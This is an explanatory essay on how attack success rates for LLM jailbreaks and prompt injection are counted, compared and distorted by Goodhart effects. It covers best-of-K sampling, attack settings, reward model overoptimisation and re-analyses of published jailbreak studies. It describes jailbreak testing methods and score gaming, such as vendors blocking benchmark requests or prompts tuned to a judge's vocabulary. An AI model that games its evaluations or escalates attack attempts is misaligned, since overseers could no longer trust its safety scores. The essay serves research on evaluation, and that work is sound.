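# How Optimising for Attack Success Rates Distorts the Measurement of AI Robustness

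## What attack success rate counts and what it is meant to measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the usual measure of how easily an attacker can make an AI system misbehave. It is the share of attack goals, or in some studies of individual responses, that a judge counts as successes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to earlier research on neural networks, where it described how well small, deliberate changes to an input could fool a network. Researchers who attack language models later made it their main measure.

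Most people who quote an ASR care about robustness, which is how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour against a stated class of attackers, including when they use attacks that weren't in the test. No test can cover every such attack, so the ASR serves as a proxy for robustness. Researchers who invent attacks get credit for raising the ASR and developers get credit for lowering it, and either group can change it without changing how robust the system is.

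### The parts of a test

Most published ASRs concern jailbreaks of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input designed to get the forbidden output anyway.

The tester starts with a list of attack goals, each a harmful request or an unwanted action. A seed prompt is the plain wording of such a request. The tester applies an attack, which changes the seed prompt or the way the model receives it, then sends the result to the target system and collects the response. A judge decides whether the response counts as a success, and the score summarises the judge's verdicts. Maple and colleagues built a test for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons using 264 seed prompts that covered eleven kinds of harm. They sent each prompt to eight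 models, first in its plain wording and then in versions transformed by known jailbreak techniques.

The target system needs a precise description, because a commercial chatbot is usually a model with filters around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, gives jailbreak results for the model without the product's full set of safeguards. OpenAI says there that the test covers one layer of its defences. Attacking the finished product would measure a different target system and would presumably give a lower ASR.

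The judge may be a simple rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) observes that researchers increasingly use software to judge responses because expert reading is slow and costly. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Some accept any response without an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt at an answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful request. Maple and colleagues cite the lack of a standard definition as one reason they could not always reproduce the ASRs in the original attack papers.

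### Counting responses and counting goals

Suppose a tester has four attack goals and collects three responses for each. The judge finds three successes among the twelve responses, each for a different goal.

| Attack goal | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Any success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failure | success | failure | yes |
| B | success | failure | failure | yes |
| C | failure | failure | success | yes |
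| D | failure | failure | failure | no |

The same verdicts on the same responses give an ASR of 3 out of 12, or 25%, per response and 3 out of 4, or 75%, per goal, if one success is enough for a goal to count. If all three successes had fallen on goal A, both rates would be 25%. When every goal has the same number of responses K, the per-goal rate lies between the per-response rate and K times that rate (up to 100%), so a reader who has only one of the two figures cannot work out the other.

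Attack success rate is currently counted both per response and per goal. Maple and colleagues divide the number of violating responses under attack by the number of responses they evaluated. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe the per-goal version, called best-of-K, which counts a goal as met if the judge marks any of up to K responses as a success. Because more attempts give an attack more chances to succeed, a best-of-K rate means little unless K is reported.

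Neither count separates the unsafe responses caused by the attack from those the system would have given anyway. In the MLCommons test, the judge marked 11.08% of responses to plain seed prompts as unsafe, and 18.65% of responses under attack. Maple and colleagues therefore also report the difference of 7.57 percentage points. They warn against treating the absolute rates as precise because their judge made many errors.

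### The quantity behind the score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) give the most careful answer so far to the question of what an ASR estimates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they borrow from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as democracy or the health of an economy. They advise defining the quantity first and the test afterwards, and complain that jailbreak studies tend to jump from a vague idea of "safety" straight to prompts, judges and tables of scores.

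The definition starts with a threat model, which in their version has three components:

- a success criterion, which fixes what kind of response truly counts as misbehaviour for a given request;
- a distribution of goals, which fixes the harmful requests in scope and how much weight each kind carries;
- constraints, which fix what the attacker knows, may do and can spend.

A bank might want to know whether outsiders can get its chatbot to help with fraud. The criterion might be whether an expert judges that a response breaks the bank's written policy. The goals would be the kinds of fraud requests the bank expects, in the proportions it expects. The constraints might allow one typed message per attempt and no access to the model's internals.

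Once these are in place, there is a definite quantity to estimate, the estimand: the probability that an attack within the constraints really succeeds on a goal drawn from the distribution. For a single response per goal, and in slightly simplified notation, it is

α = P[ s(L(τ(P))) = 1 ],

where P is a seed prompt drawn at random from the distribution of goals, τ is the change that the attack makes to it, L is the target system, and s equals 1 when the response truly meets the success criterion.

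Nobody can compute α directly, so the tester uses a finite list of seed prompts in place of the distribution, a judge in place of the true criterion, and code or instructions to produce attacks within the constraints. The ASR is the average of the judge's verdicts over that list. It estimates α the way a poll of a thousand voters estimates an election result.

The constraints alone can make a large difference, so one model can have several ASRs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures that OpenAI published for attacks that try to override a model's instructions. The largest GPT-5.6 model failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly from the user and were written by OpenAI's own automated attacker. Its average ASR was 3.77% when the attacks were hidden in material it was processing, such as an email or a web page.

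An ASR can mislead because it differs from the estimand, which is ordinary measurement error, or because the estimand differs from what people care about. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a deliberately silly criterion, under which a system misbehaves whenever its response contains the word "hibiscus". Even if a judge applied that rule flawlessly, the resulting rate would have no bearing on safety.

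### When two rates are comparable

People usually compare ASRs to judge whether one system is safer than another, or whether a new attack is stronger than an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues explain what this involves with the example of a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Survival was clearly higher in the trial, but calling the new treatment better extends that result to patients outside the trial, and assumes that three-year survival is a good measure of "better", whatever the side effects and the cost.

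Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. A medical journal would reject this comparison, and adding patients would not fix it, because the two figures estimate different things. Chouldechova and colleagues find the same mistake in well-cited jailbreak research, for instance where one attack is tried hundreds of times on each goal and the attack it is compared with is tried only once.

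Their first condition, conceptual coherence, therefore requires the two estimands to be quantities whose comparison would support the claim. The second, measurement validity, requires each ASR to be a valid measurement of its own estimand. The seed prompts must represent the intended goals, and the judge must track the true criterion, which it may do better for some systems than for others. If both conditions hold, the comparison is meaningful.

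The first condition can fail unnoticed when a study compares kinds of harm. A study may report a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech and conclude that the system is weaker against requests for adult content. If the prompts happened to be mild in one category and extreme in the other, the gap may reflect the prompts rather than the system. The comparison would make sense if the prompts came from real users' conversations, but it would then measure how often the system goes wrong in ordinary use.

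Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same prompts, judge and settings for every system is neither enough for a fair comparison nor always necessary. A developer may have trained the newer of two systems on the test itself, which would make the comparison unfair even under identical conditions. Sometimes the test material has to differ. For example, a fair measure of toxic speech in Canada would need different material in English and in French, under one shared definition.

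Larger samples do not correct a biased judge either; they only reduce sampling error. Nguyen and colleagues test each attack on 50 requests. If those requests were drawn at random, an ASR of 50% would have a margin of sampling error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. But benchmark prompts are seldom random draws. Maple and colleagues kept only prompts that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely, ranked them by how many models had responded safely, and had two reviewers pick the ones best suited to transformation. This is a sensible way to find prompts on which a jailbreak can make a difference, but the resulting rate applies to a selected set of requests, which they say is not a random sample of each hazard.

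A real attacker chooses the goal, so an average over a distribution of goals may be a poor measure of the risk from someone who wants one particular thing and will keep trying until it works. The framework can accommodate this, since an estimand can be the attacker's best case instead of an average, but the tester has to state which it is, and few do. Chouldechova and colleagues report that definitions of ASR are frequently ambiguous and that the published code often omits the calculation. Their earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), argued more bluntly that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version explains when they can be compared, which seems to us more useful for anybody choosing between two products.

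### Who wants the number to move

Researchers proposing a new attack want a high ASR, because their case for publication usually rests on beating earlier attacks, while those proposing a defence want a low one, often on the same prompts and with the same judge. According to Mu, the judge's verdicts become success rates in attack papers, measures of robustness in defence papers, and rankings of attacks and models in benchmarks.

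Developers of commercial models share the defender's interest, with more at stake. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed greater robustness to jailbreaks than the previous model among the seven most important things to know about the launch. OpenAI's system cards reverse the scale and report a "worst-case defender success rate", for which higher is better. A company with an interest in good results may still disclose bad ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, reported a decline on this measure from an earlier model and called the results "directional rather than definitive".

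Buyers and regulators need an accurate ASR, whether it is high or low, and they are likely to read a low one as a sign of a safe product. Maple and colleagues expect some benchmarks to support purchasing, model release decisions and reports to regulators, and they ask that such benchmarks state which attacks and harms they leave out. TechRepublic similarly cautions that OpenAI's figures describe attack attempts in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. A reader who sees only the percentage will miss this distinction. The people who produce the number therefore have reasons to push it in one direction, as Goodhart's law describes, and those who rely on it most have the least control over it.

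### The benchmarks behind the practice

Much of this competition takes place on four public benchmarks. AdvBench (Zou and colleagues, 2023) is a list of 520 harmful instructions. HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) is a shared framework for comparing automated attacks and models' refusals, and it uses a specially trained classifier as the judge. JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues, 2024) combines 100 harmful and 100 harmless behaviours with stated threat models, a language-model judge and a public collection of attacks. StrongREJECT (Souly and colleagues, 2024) grades how specific and convincing a response is, because a response that isn't a refusal can still be useless to the attacker.

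All four were still in use in 2026. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests defences on AdvBench and HarmBench, and *ALTSTEER* (2026), a defence paper from August, uses AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Even Nguyen and colleagues, who study the weakness of ASR comparisons, take their 50 requests from AdvBench and one of their three judging procedures from StrongREJECT. AdvBench's prompts have been public for more than three years.

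### What a single success proves

Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, began as a search for examples. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their critique of ASRs where it serves as an "existence proof". If a competent person has checked a response and found that it really gives the forbidden help, we can conclude, without a distribution of goals or an estimand, that the system can produce such a response under the conditions of the test.

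Researchers can also find jailbreaks in a model with a reassuring score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, did about as well on StrongREJECT as two of the company's earlier models. Several groups of researchers still reported jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. These reports are consistent with the score, because any robustness rate below 100% leaves room for successful attacks.

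Finding no successful attacks does not show that a system is robust. If a tester draws 100 goals at random and sees no success, the true success probability for that attack could still be close to 3%, at the 95% confidence level, and the result does not cover attacks the tester never tried. A verified success, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, does not establish how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. One good example is enough for a developer to start repairing a weakness, but a buyer who has one for each of two systems needs a rate to find out which is harder to attack.

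## Goodhart's law and its variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Economists measure the money supply in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, usually most severely for the measure that the central bank had targeted. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and writes that he never expected people to use it seriously.

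The American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably described the problem before Goodhart. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in 1974, Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and that the indicator will then tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is supposed to monitor.

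The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. She took the idea from a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin.

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern made different claims, though people often treat them as one law. Goodhart's was about a relationship between two quantities. A central bank could still count the money correctly in 1975, but it could no longer infer much about inflation from the count. The equivalent in attack testing would be a correctly calculated ASR that no longer tracks robustness. Campbell expected pressure on an indicator to damage the activity being measured as well as the indicator. Researchers might, for instance, neglect attacks that matter in favour of attacks that score well. Strathern's wording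 leaves out the relationship and, taken literally, would make any measure useless as soon as somebody made it a target.

Some measures remain good even when they become targets. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a good measure of progress towards eliminating the disease. Davies reads Goodhart as warning about proxies for the internal state of a complex system, which nobody can observe directly, and advises people to target the thing they care about instead. This is hard to do for robustness because no test can cover every attack, and in this respect the ASR is more like the money supply than the temperature of a room.

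Goodhart adds in his encyclopedia entry that authorities that have set a target like to show that they have met it, and may therefore be lenient about manipulation. A developer that runs its own attack tests faces the same temptation.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the classification that most AI researchers use. It defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimising a proxy destroys the proxy's statistical relationship with the goal. Optimising here means anything that favours higher scores, from picking the best of several candidates to training a model on the score.

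The regressional effect arises because a high score is usually partly due to error, so selecting for the score also selects for the error. For example, a researcher who tries fifty versions of an attack on the same requests and publishes the best one has probably picked a version that was lucky as well as good. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect the simplest, and unavoidable because it occurs whenever the proxy is inexact.

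Extremal effects occur when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. In attack testing, a judge that is reliable on ordinary responses might classify nonsense as harmful advice when an attack pushes responses far from the judge's training data.

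In the causal variant, an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. One example in the paper is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. Similarly, a developer might notice that safe responses tend to begin with an apology and train its model to apologise first. This would lower the ASR under a judge that looks for apologies, even if the model then gave the forbidden help.

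An adversarial effect needs a second party whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. Similarly, a vendor that knows a customer will choose by ASR on a public benchmark might block that benchmark's requests and leave the rest of the product unchanged. The adversary here is whoever gains from a misleading score, which may well be the defender. This can confuse readers from computer security, where the adversary is the attacker.

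The variants often occur together, and the vendor in the example also makes a causal intervention. Distinguishing them is still useful because they call for different remedies. A larger test would reduce the error in the lucky researcher's result, but it would not fix the problem with the model that apologises.

### A score made of goal and error

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Let G be the goal, M the score, and

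M = G + error.

In a comparison of attacks, the goal G could be an attack's true probability of success and the metric M its attack success rate (ASR). In a comparison of defences, G could be robustness and M the share of attacks the system resisted.

Suppose that G and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. If a candidate scores 3, its G and error add up to 3. Because the two have the same distribution, they have the same expected value given that score, so the expected value of G is 1.5.

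Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normal distributions. With both averages at zero, it is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

If the error had a third of the variance of G, a candidate that scored 3 would have an expected G of 2.25. If the error had three times the variance of G, the expected G would be 0.75.

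A second test of the same candidate, with an independent error, would also give 1.5 on average. Someone comparing the two results might conclude that the attack had stopped working or the defence had weakened, even though neither had changed. The candidate with the highest score is still the best choice available, because the expected G rises steadily with M.

Among the highest scores, the correlation between M and G depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how this correlation changes as the top-scoring group gets smaller. With normally distributed errors, it falls towards zero extremely slowly. In the equal-variance example, it is 0.71 over all candidates, about 0.30 within the top 1% and about 0.22 within the top 0.01%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign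 Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign" because stricter selection still produces a higher G, even though the score becomes a poor guide to differences among the top-scoring candidates.

Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. Extreme values are far more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, than in a bell curve, such as that of human height. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the correlation between score and goal can become negative among top scores. The highest-scoring candidates then tend to be worse than others that also pass a high threshold.

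A heavy-tailed error that passes a high threshold tends to pass it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the threshold. Suppose a goal, G, runs from 0 to 1, each candidate's score is G plus an error, and a selector keeps only scores above 10. A candidate with G = 0 needs an error above 10 to qualify, and one with G = 1 needs an error above 9. If the errors follow a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution) with an exponent of 4.5, the qualifying candidates with G = 0 score 14 on average and those with G = 1 score 13.6. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for a goal of this kind, the expected G rose at first as they raised the threshold, then dropped sharply, and ended at the value expected from a random choice.

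How much selection it takes to cause harm varies widely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when errors have a heavy tail, even a score that correlates at 0.99 with the goal can mislead someone who selects less than the top 14% of candidates. If the goal also has a heavy tail, the harm may begin much later. In one of their examples, it appeared only at around the best one in four million.

These theorems don't apply directly to an ASR, which can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points. Errors in attack testing are also unlikely to be independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption and found that the normal case remained benign. But in a heavy-tailed example where poor candidates tended to have the largest errors, selection drove the goal to its minimum. In attack testing, a judge's average accuracy is therefore probably a poor guide to how reliable it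 will be under selection. A judge that is slightly wrong about everything may do less damage than one that is right about 99% of responses and completely wrong about a rare kind that an optimised attack can find.

### Over-optimisation in an experiment

The best-known experiment on this question comes from Gao and colleagues. Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then optimise the chatbot to score well with it. The reward model is a proxy for human preference. Checking every stage of the optimisation against real people would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies.

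They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. (Best-of-K scoring of attacks has a similar structure, with the judge as the proxy.) Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to produce higher-scoring responses. Under both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

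For best-of-n, the gold reward closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's responses from their starting point (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions), and α and β are constants for a given proxy. At small distances the gain, αd, is larger than the loss, βd². The loss grows faster, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, but with a logarithm in the formula. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more data also withstood optimisation better, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave hardly any improvement.

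Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall in gold reward, because under that model the gold reward would have risen as long as the proxy's score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, a proxy might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

An important limitation of the experiment is that the gold reward is also the output of a model. The experiment can show how a proxy drifts away from the model that labelled its data, but not how those labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so they didn't expect to see adversarial effects.

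Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar declines under training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that either the amount of optimisation or the amount of preference data limits the true gain, whichever limit is tighter. The data limit rises roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 40%.

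Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the rise and fall is not inevitable. A proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Wahi cites research on best-of-n and related methods that found several curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

### Telling Goodhart effects from other faults

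An ASR can mislead even without optimisation, because some measures are poor from the start. The "hibiscus" criterion, for example, was worthless before anybody competed on it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats choosing a metric close to the goal and preventing people from gaming it as separate problems. Where the score and the goal share a scale, Wahi suggests measuring the gap between them before and after optimisation. Any initial gap is a fault in the measure, and only growth in the gap can be a Goodhart effect.

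Sampling noise moves a score up or down by chance and averages out over repeated tests. It becomes a regressional effect only when somebody tests many candidates and keeps the best, because the errors in the selected scores are then mostly favourable.

Training on test items is a borderline case of Goodhart's law. It is better to treat it as a separate fault, and to call it a Goodhart effect only if somebody did it, or tolerated it, for the sake of the score. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes it as an extreme case of the law, on the grounds that the test then measures how well a model handles data it already knows. But a developer can train on a public benchmark by accident, by collecting text from the web, without ever looking at the score. The benchmark's questions might also remain a good measure for any system that hasn't seen them. Testers can look for such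 training by using fresh items.

Fraud also deserves its own category. Manheim and Garrabrant count a teacher who alters grades as a causal case, which is correct in their terms. But a researcher who invents an attack success rate has not optimised a measurement, because they never made one. An audit of the records could expose the invention, whereas the Goodhart effects that are hardest to detect involve people who honestly report what they found.

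These distinctions lead to a test with three parts. A case counts as a Goodhart effect when all of the following are true:

1. Someone selected attacks, systems or test settings for their score, or trained a system to improve it.
2. The score improved.
3. An independent measure of the goal did not improve in step.

The goal improves "in step" with the score if it improves by as much as one would expect from their relationship before the optimisation. A goal that improves by half that much already meets the third condition, but this case is much milder than one in which the goal gets worse.

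Wahi reports an example from outside attack testing that meets all three. In a production system that identified defects, new instructions for a language model raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The instructions used vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The model's precision in identifying defects, which did not depend on that vocabulary, stayed the same.

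The third condition is the hardest to establish, because the second measure must not share the first one's errors. Two judges built from similar models may well make the same mistakes, and Gao and colleagues raise a similar worry about the reward models in their experiment. In attack testing, an independent measure could be an expert's careful reading of a sample of responses, a new set of requests, or attacks designed after the defence was complete. These measures can also be wrong. Wahi advises researchers to state what their independent evaluation actually measures. Any difference between the two measures also has to be larger than the sampling error in both.

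### Whether the law is too loose to test

People have attached Goodhart's name to so many failures that a sceptic may wonder whether any result could count against the law. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that wide use has perhaps made the term ambiguous. The sceptic's objection succeeds against the popular version of the law, because someone who believes it can treat a measure's failure as confirmation and explain a measure that remains reliable by saying the pressure must have been too weak.

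The objection fails against the narrower claims because they can turn out to be false. If errors are independent and normal, the true reward never falls as the proxy rises. It did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so the assumption of independent normal errors was wrong for their case. They also worked out their best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 before running the experiment with n up to 60,000, and they report that it predicted the gold reward accurately. The three-part test can also come out negative. If an independent measure improves as much as the score, there was no Goodhart effect, however strong the incentive to produce one.

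The sceptic is also right that we cannot use the law to predict how large the effect will be or when it will begin unless we know how the errors behave at the extremes. The incentives of attack authors and developers are a good reason to look for Goodhart effects in published ASRs, but they are not evidence that any particular ASR is distorted. Without an independent measurement, we cannot check the third condition, so we don't know whether the ASR is distorted.

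## How attempts, settings and prompts change the score

An ASR can be misleading even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the tester decides how many times to try each goal, which attack settings to report and which requests to include. These decisions can change the score substantially even when the attack and the target system stay the same. This section assumes a perfect judge to separate their effects from judging errors.

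### One success in K attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Suppose that a single attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success, which is what best-of-K scoring counts, is therefore

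1 − (1 − p)^K.

This grows quickly with K, even when p is small:

| Success probability of one attempt | K = 10 | K = 90 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attack that works once in a hundred attempts thus scores about 60% with 90 attempts per goal and 98% with 392. Attack authors gain from a large K, and developers gain from reporting only the first attempt. (With an imperfect judge, false positives accumulate over the attempts as well.)

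The formula describes one goal, whereas an ASR averages over many goals that may differ in difficulty. Suppose ten goals have an average single-attempt success rate of 20%. If p is 20% for every goal, an attacker who makes fifty attempts at each will almost certainly achieve all ten. If attacks always succeed on two goals and never on the other eight, the rate stays at 20% however many attempts the attacker makes. When attempts are independent, using the average p in the formula gives an upper limit on the best-of-K rate, and the true rate may be far lower.

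The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Anthropic's 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt on every goal had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Some goals must have been much harder than others, or the attempts must have tended to fail together. In either case, the success rate for a hundred attempts could not be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone.

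### A published comparison, re-examined

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper in which Huang, Gupta and colleagues proposed an attack that collects many responses from the target model under different settings. Against the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's open model Llama 2, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for an older attack called GCG. They concluded that their own was more effective.

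The two figures measure different things. For the new attack, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. For GCG, they collected one response per goal. A goal with p = 1% would count as met about 98% of the time if the attacker had 392 responses and could recognise a success, but only 1% of the time with one response.

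The 0.89 is not strictly a best-of-392 rate, because the scoring model might have missed a successful response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the judge to pick the response instead made only a modest difference, perhaps because Huang and colleagues had trained the scoring model in the same way as the judge.

A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too. GCG optimises its attack over 500 steps, so there were plenty of intermediate versions to try. The new attack might still have won, but we can't tell from the published figures. The mismatch in attempts may well have been an honest oversight.

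In the second part of the re-analysis, Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the settings mattered. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, so that they could compare repeated attempts under one setting with single attempts under many. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random.

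They attribute this to the spread of p across requests. Under the more random settings, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others rose from a probability of practically zero to slightly above it. The average hardly changed, but under best-of-K scoring even a small p adds a lot to the score, as the table above shows, and a large p adds little more.

Suppose that, for the ten goals from earlier, more randomness lowers p from 100% to 60% for the two easy goals and raises it from 0% to 10% for the eight impossible ones. The single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate rises from 20% to over 99%. A researcher who saw only the best-of-49 rate would conclude that the new setting had made the model far more vulnerable. That would be true for an attacker with 49 attempts, but an attacker with one attempt would, on average, succeed as often as before.

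On the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the single-attempt rate also rose noticeably with randomness. The settings can therefore affect a single attempt, but in the larger model most of the apparent gain came from counting the best of many responses.

### The plain request, repeated

The third part of the re-analysis concerns the baseline that an attack should have to beat. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, and counted a goal as met if any of about 50 attempts succeeded. Their baseline was the success rate of the plain request with no attack applied, but they collected only one response per request to measure it.

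On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, one of the safest models in that comparison, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best attack reached 88%, with a margin of 4 percentage points either way. The attack seemed to add 57 percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the same 160 requests in plain wording, 50 times each, under a setting that makes responses highly varied. At least one of the 50 responses succeeded for 83% of the requests. Most of the other 16 attacks had scored below 60% on this model.

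The scores of 0.83 and 0.88 come from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two judges to agree on most responses but did not test this, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that one method is stronger. They also made the model's responses more random, which people using a finished chatbot usually can't do. Even so, much of the 57-point gain may have come from the extra attempts, which anyone can make without inventing a new attack.

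Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask authors who report best-of-K rates to show that their attack beats K repetitions of the plain request. This seems reasonable, since the baseline needs only the same K, the same judge and the same access to the model's settings. An attack that fails to beat it may still be useful, for example if it succeeds in fewer attempts, but then the authors should report the reduction in attempts instead of the final rate.

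### One setting out of many

Attacks have settings of their own, such as how many rounds they run, and a paper's headline figure often comes from the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, cite an attack whose success rate on the model Claude 2 went from 24% to 74% with a single change of setting. They propose two measures to go with the headline figure. The first is the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

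VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

where the best and the mean are taken over all the settings tested. It is 0 if every setting does equally well, and approaches 1 if one setting does far better than the rest. The second measure, Union Coverage, is the share of goals that the attack meets under at least one of the settings.

In one experiment, they ran an attack called PAIR on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 100 requests from HarmBench. PAIR uses a second language model to revise its attempts, and comes with three sets of instructions for that model. They tested each set with one, two and three rounds of revision, which makes nine settings.

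| Instructions | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Set B | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Set C | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best of the nine settings scored 69% and the mean of all nine was 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425. Union Coverage was 88% across just the three sets of instructions at three rounds, so it might be higher across all nine settings.

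The headline figure of 69% would overstate the attack's typical success rate, which averages about 40% across the nine settings. It would also understate the model's total exposure, because 19 of the 100 requests failed with set C at three rounds but succeeded with set A or B. A developer who fixed only the weaknesses found with set C could leave the model vulnerable to those 19 requests.

Readers may not be able to tell from a measure's name which figure they have. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" both for the success rate of the single best version of an attack and for the share of goals that any version meets. In the PAIR experiment, "Top-1" could therefore mean 69% or 88%. They add that some researchers score an attack on the same requests they used to build it, while others score it on new ones, and that both groups call the result an ASR.

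Part of the gap between 69% and 88% may come from repeated attempts. Maple and colleagues attribute it to the settings complementing each other, meaning that each works on different requests. But an attacker who uses three sets of instructions also gets three attempts. The experiment ran each setting only once, so we don't know how many of the nineteen requests would have succeeded on a second or third run of set C. The repeated-sampling baseline would help here too. It would involve running the best setting three times and counting as complementarity only the coverage that the three different settings add beyond that.

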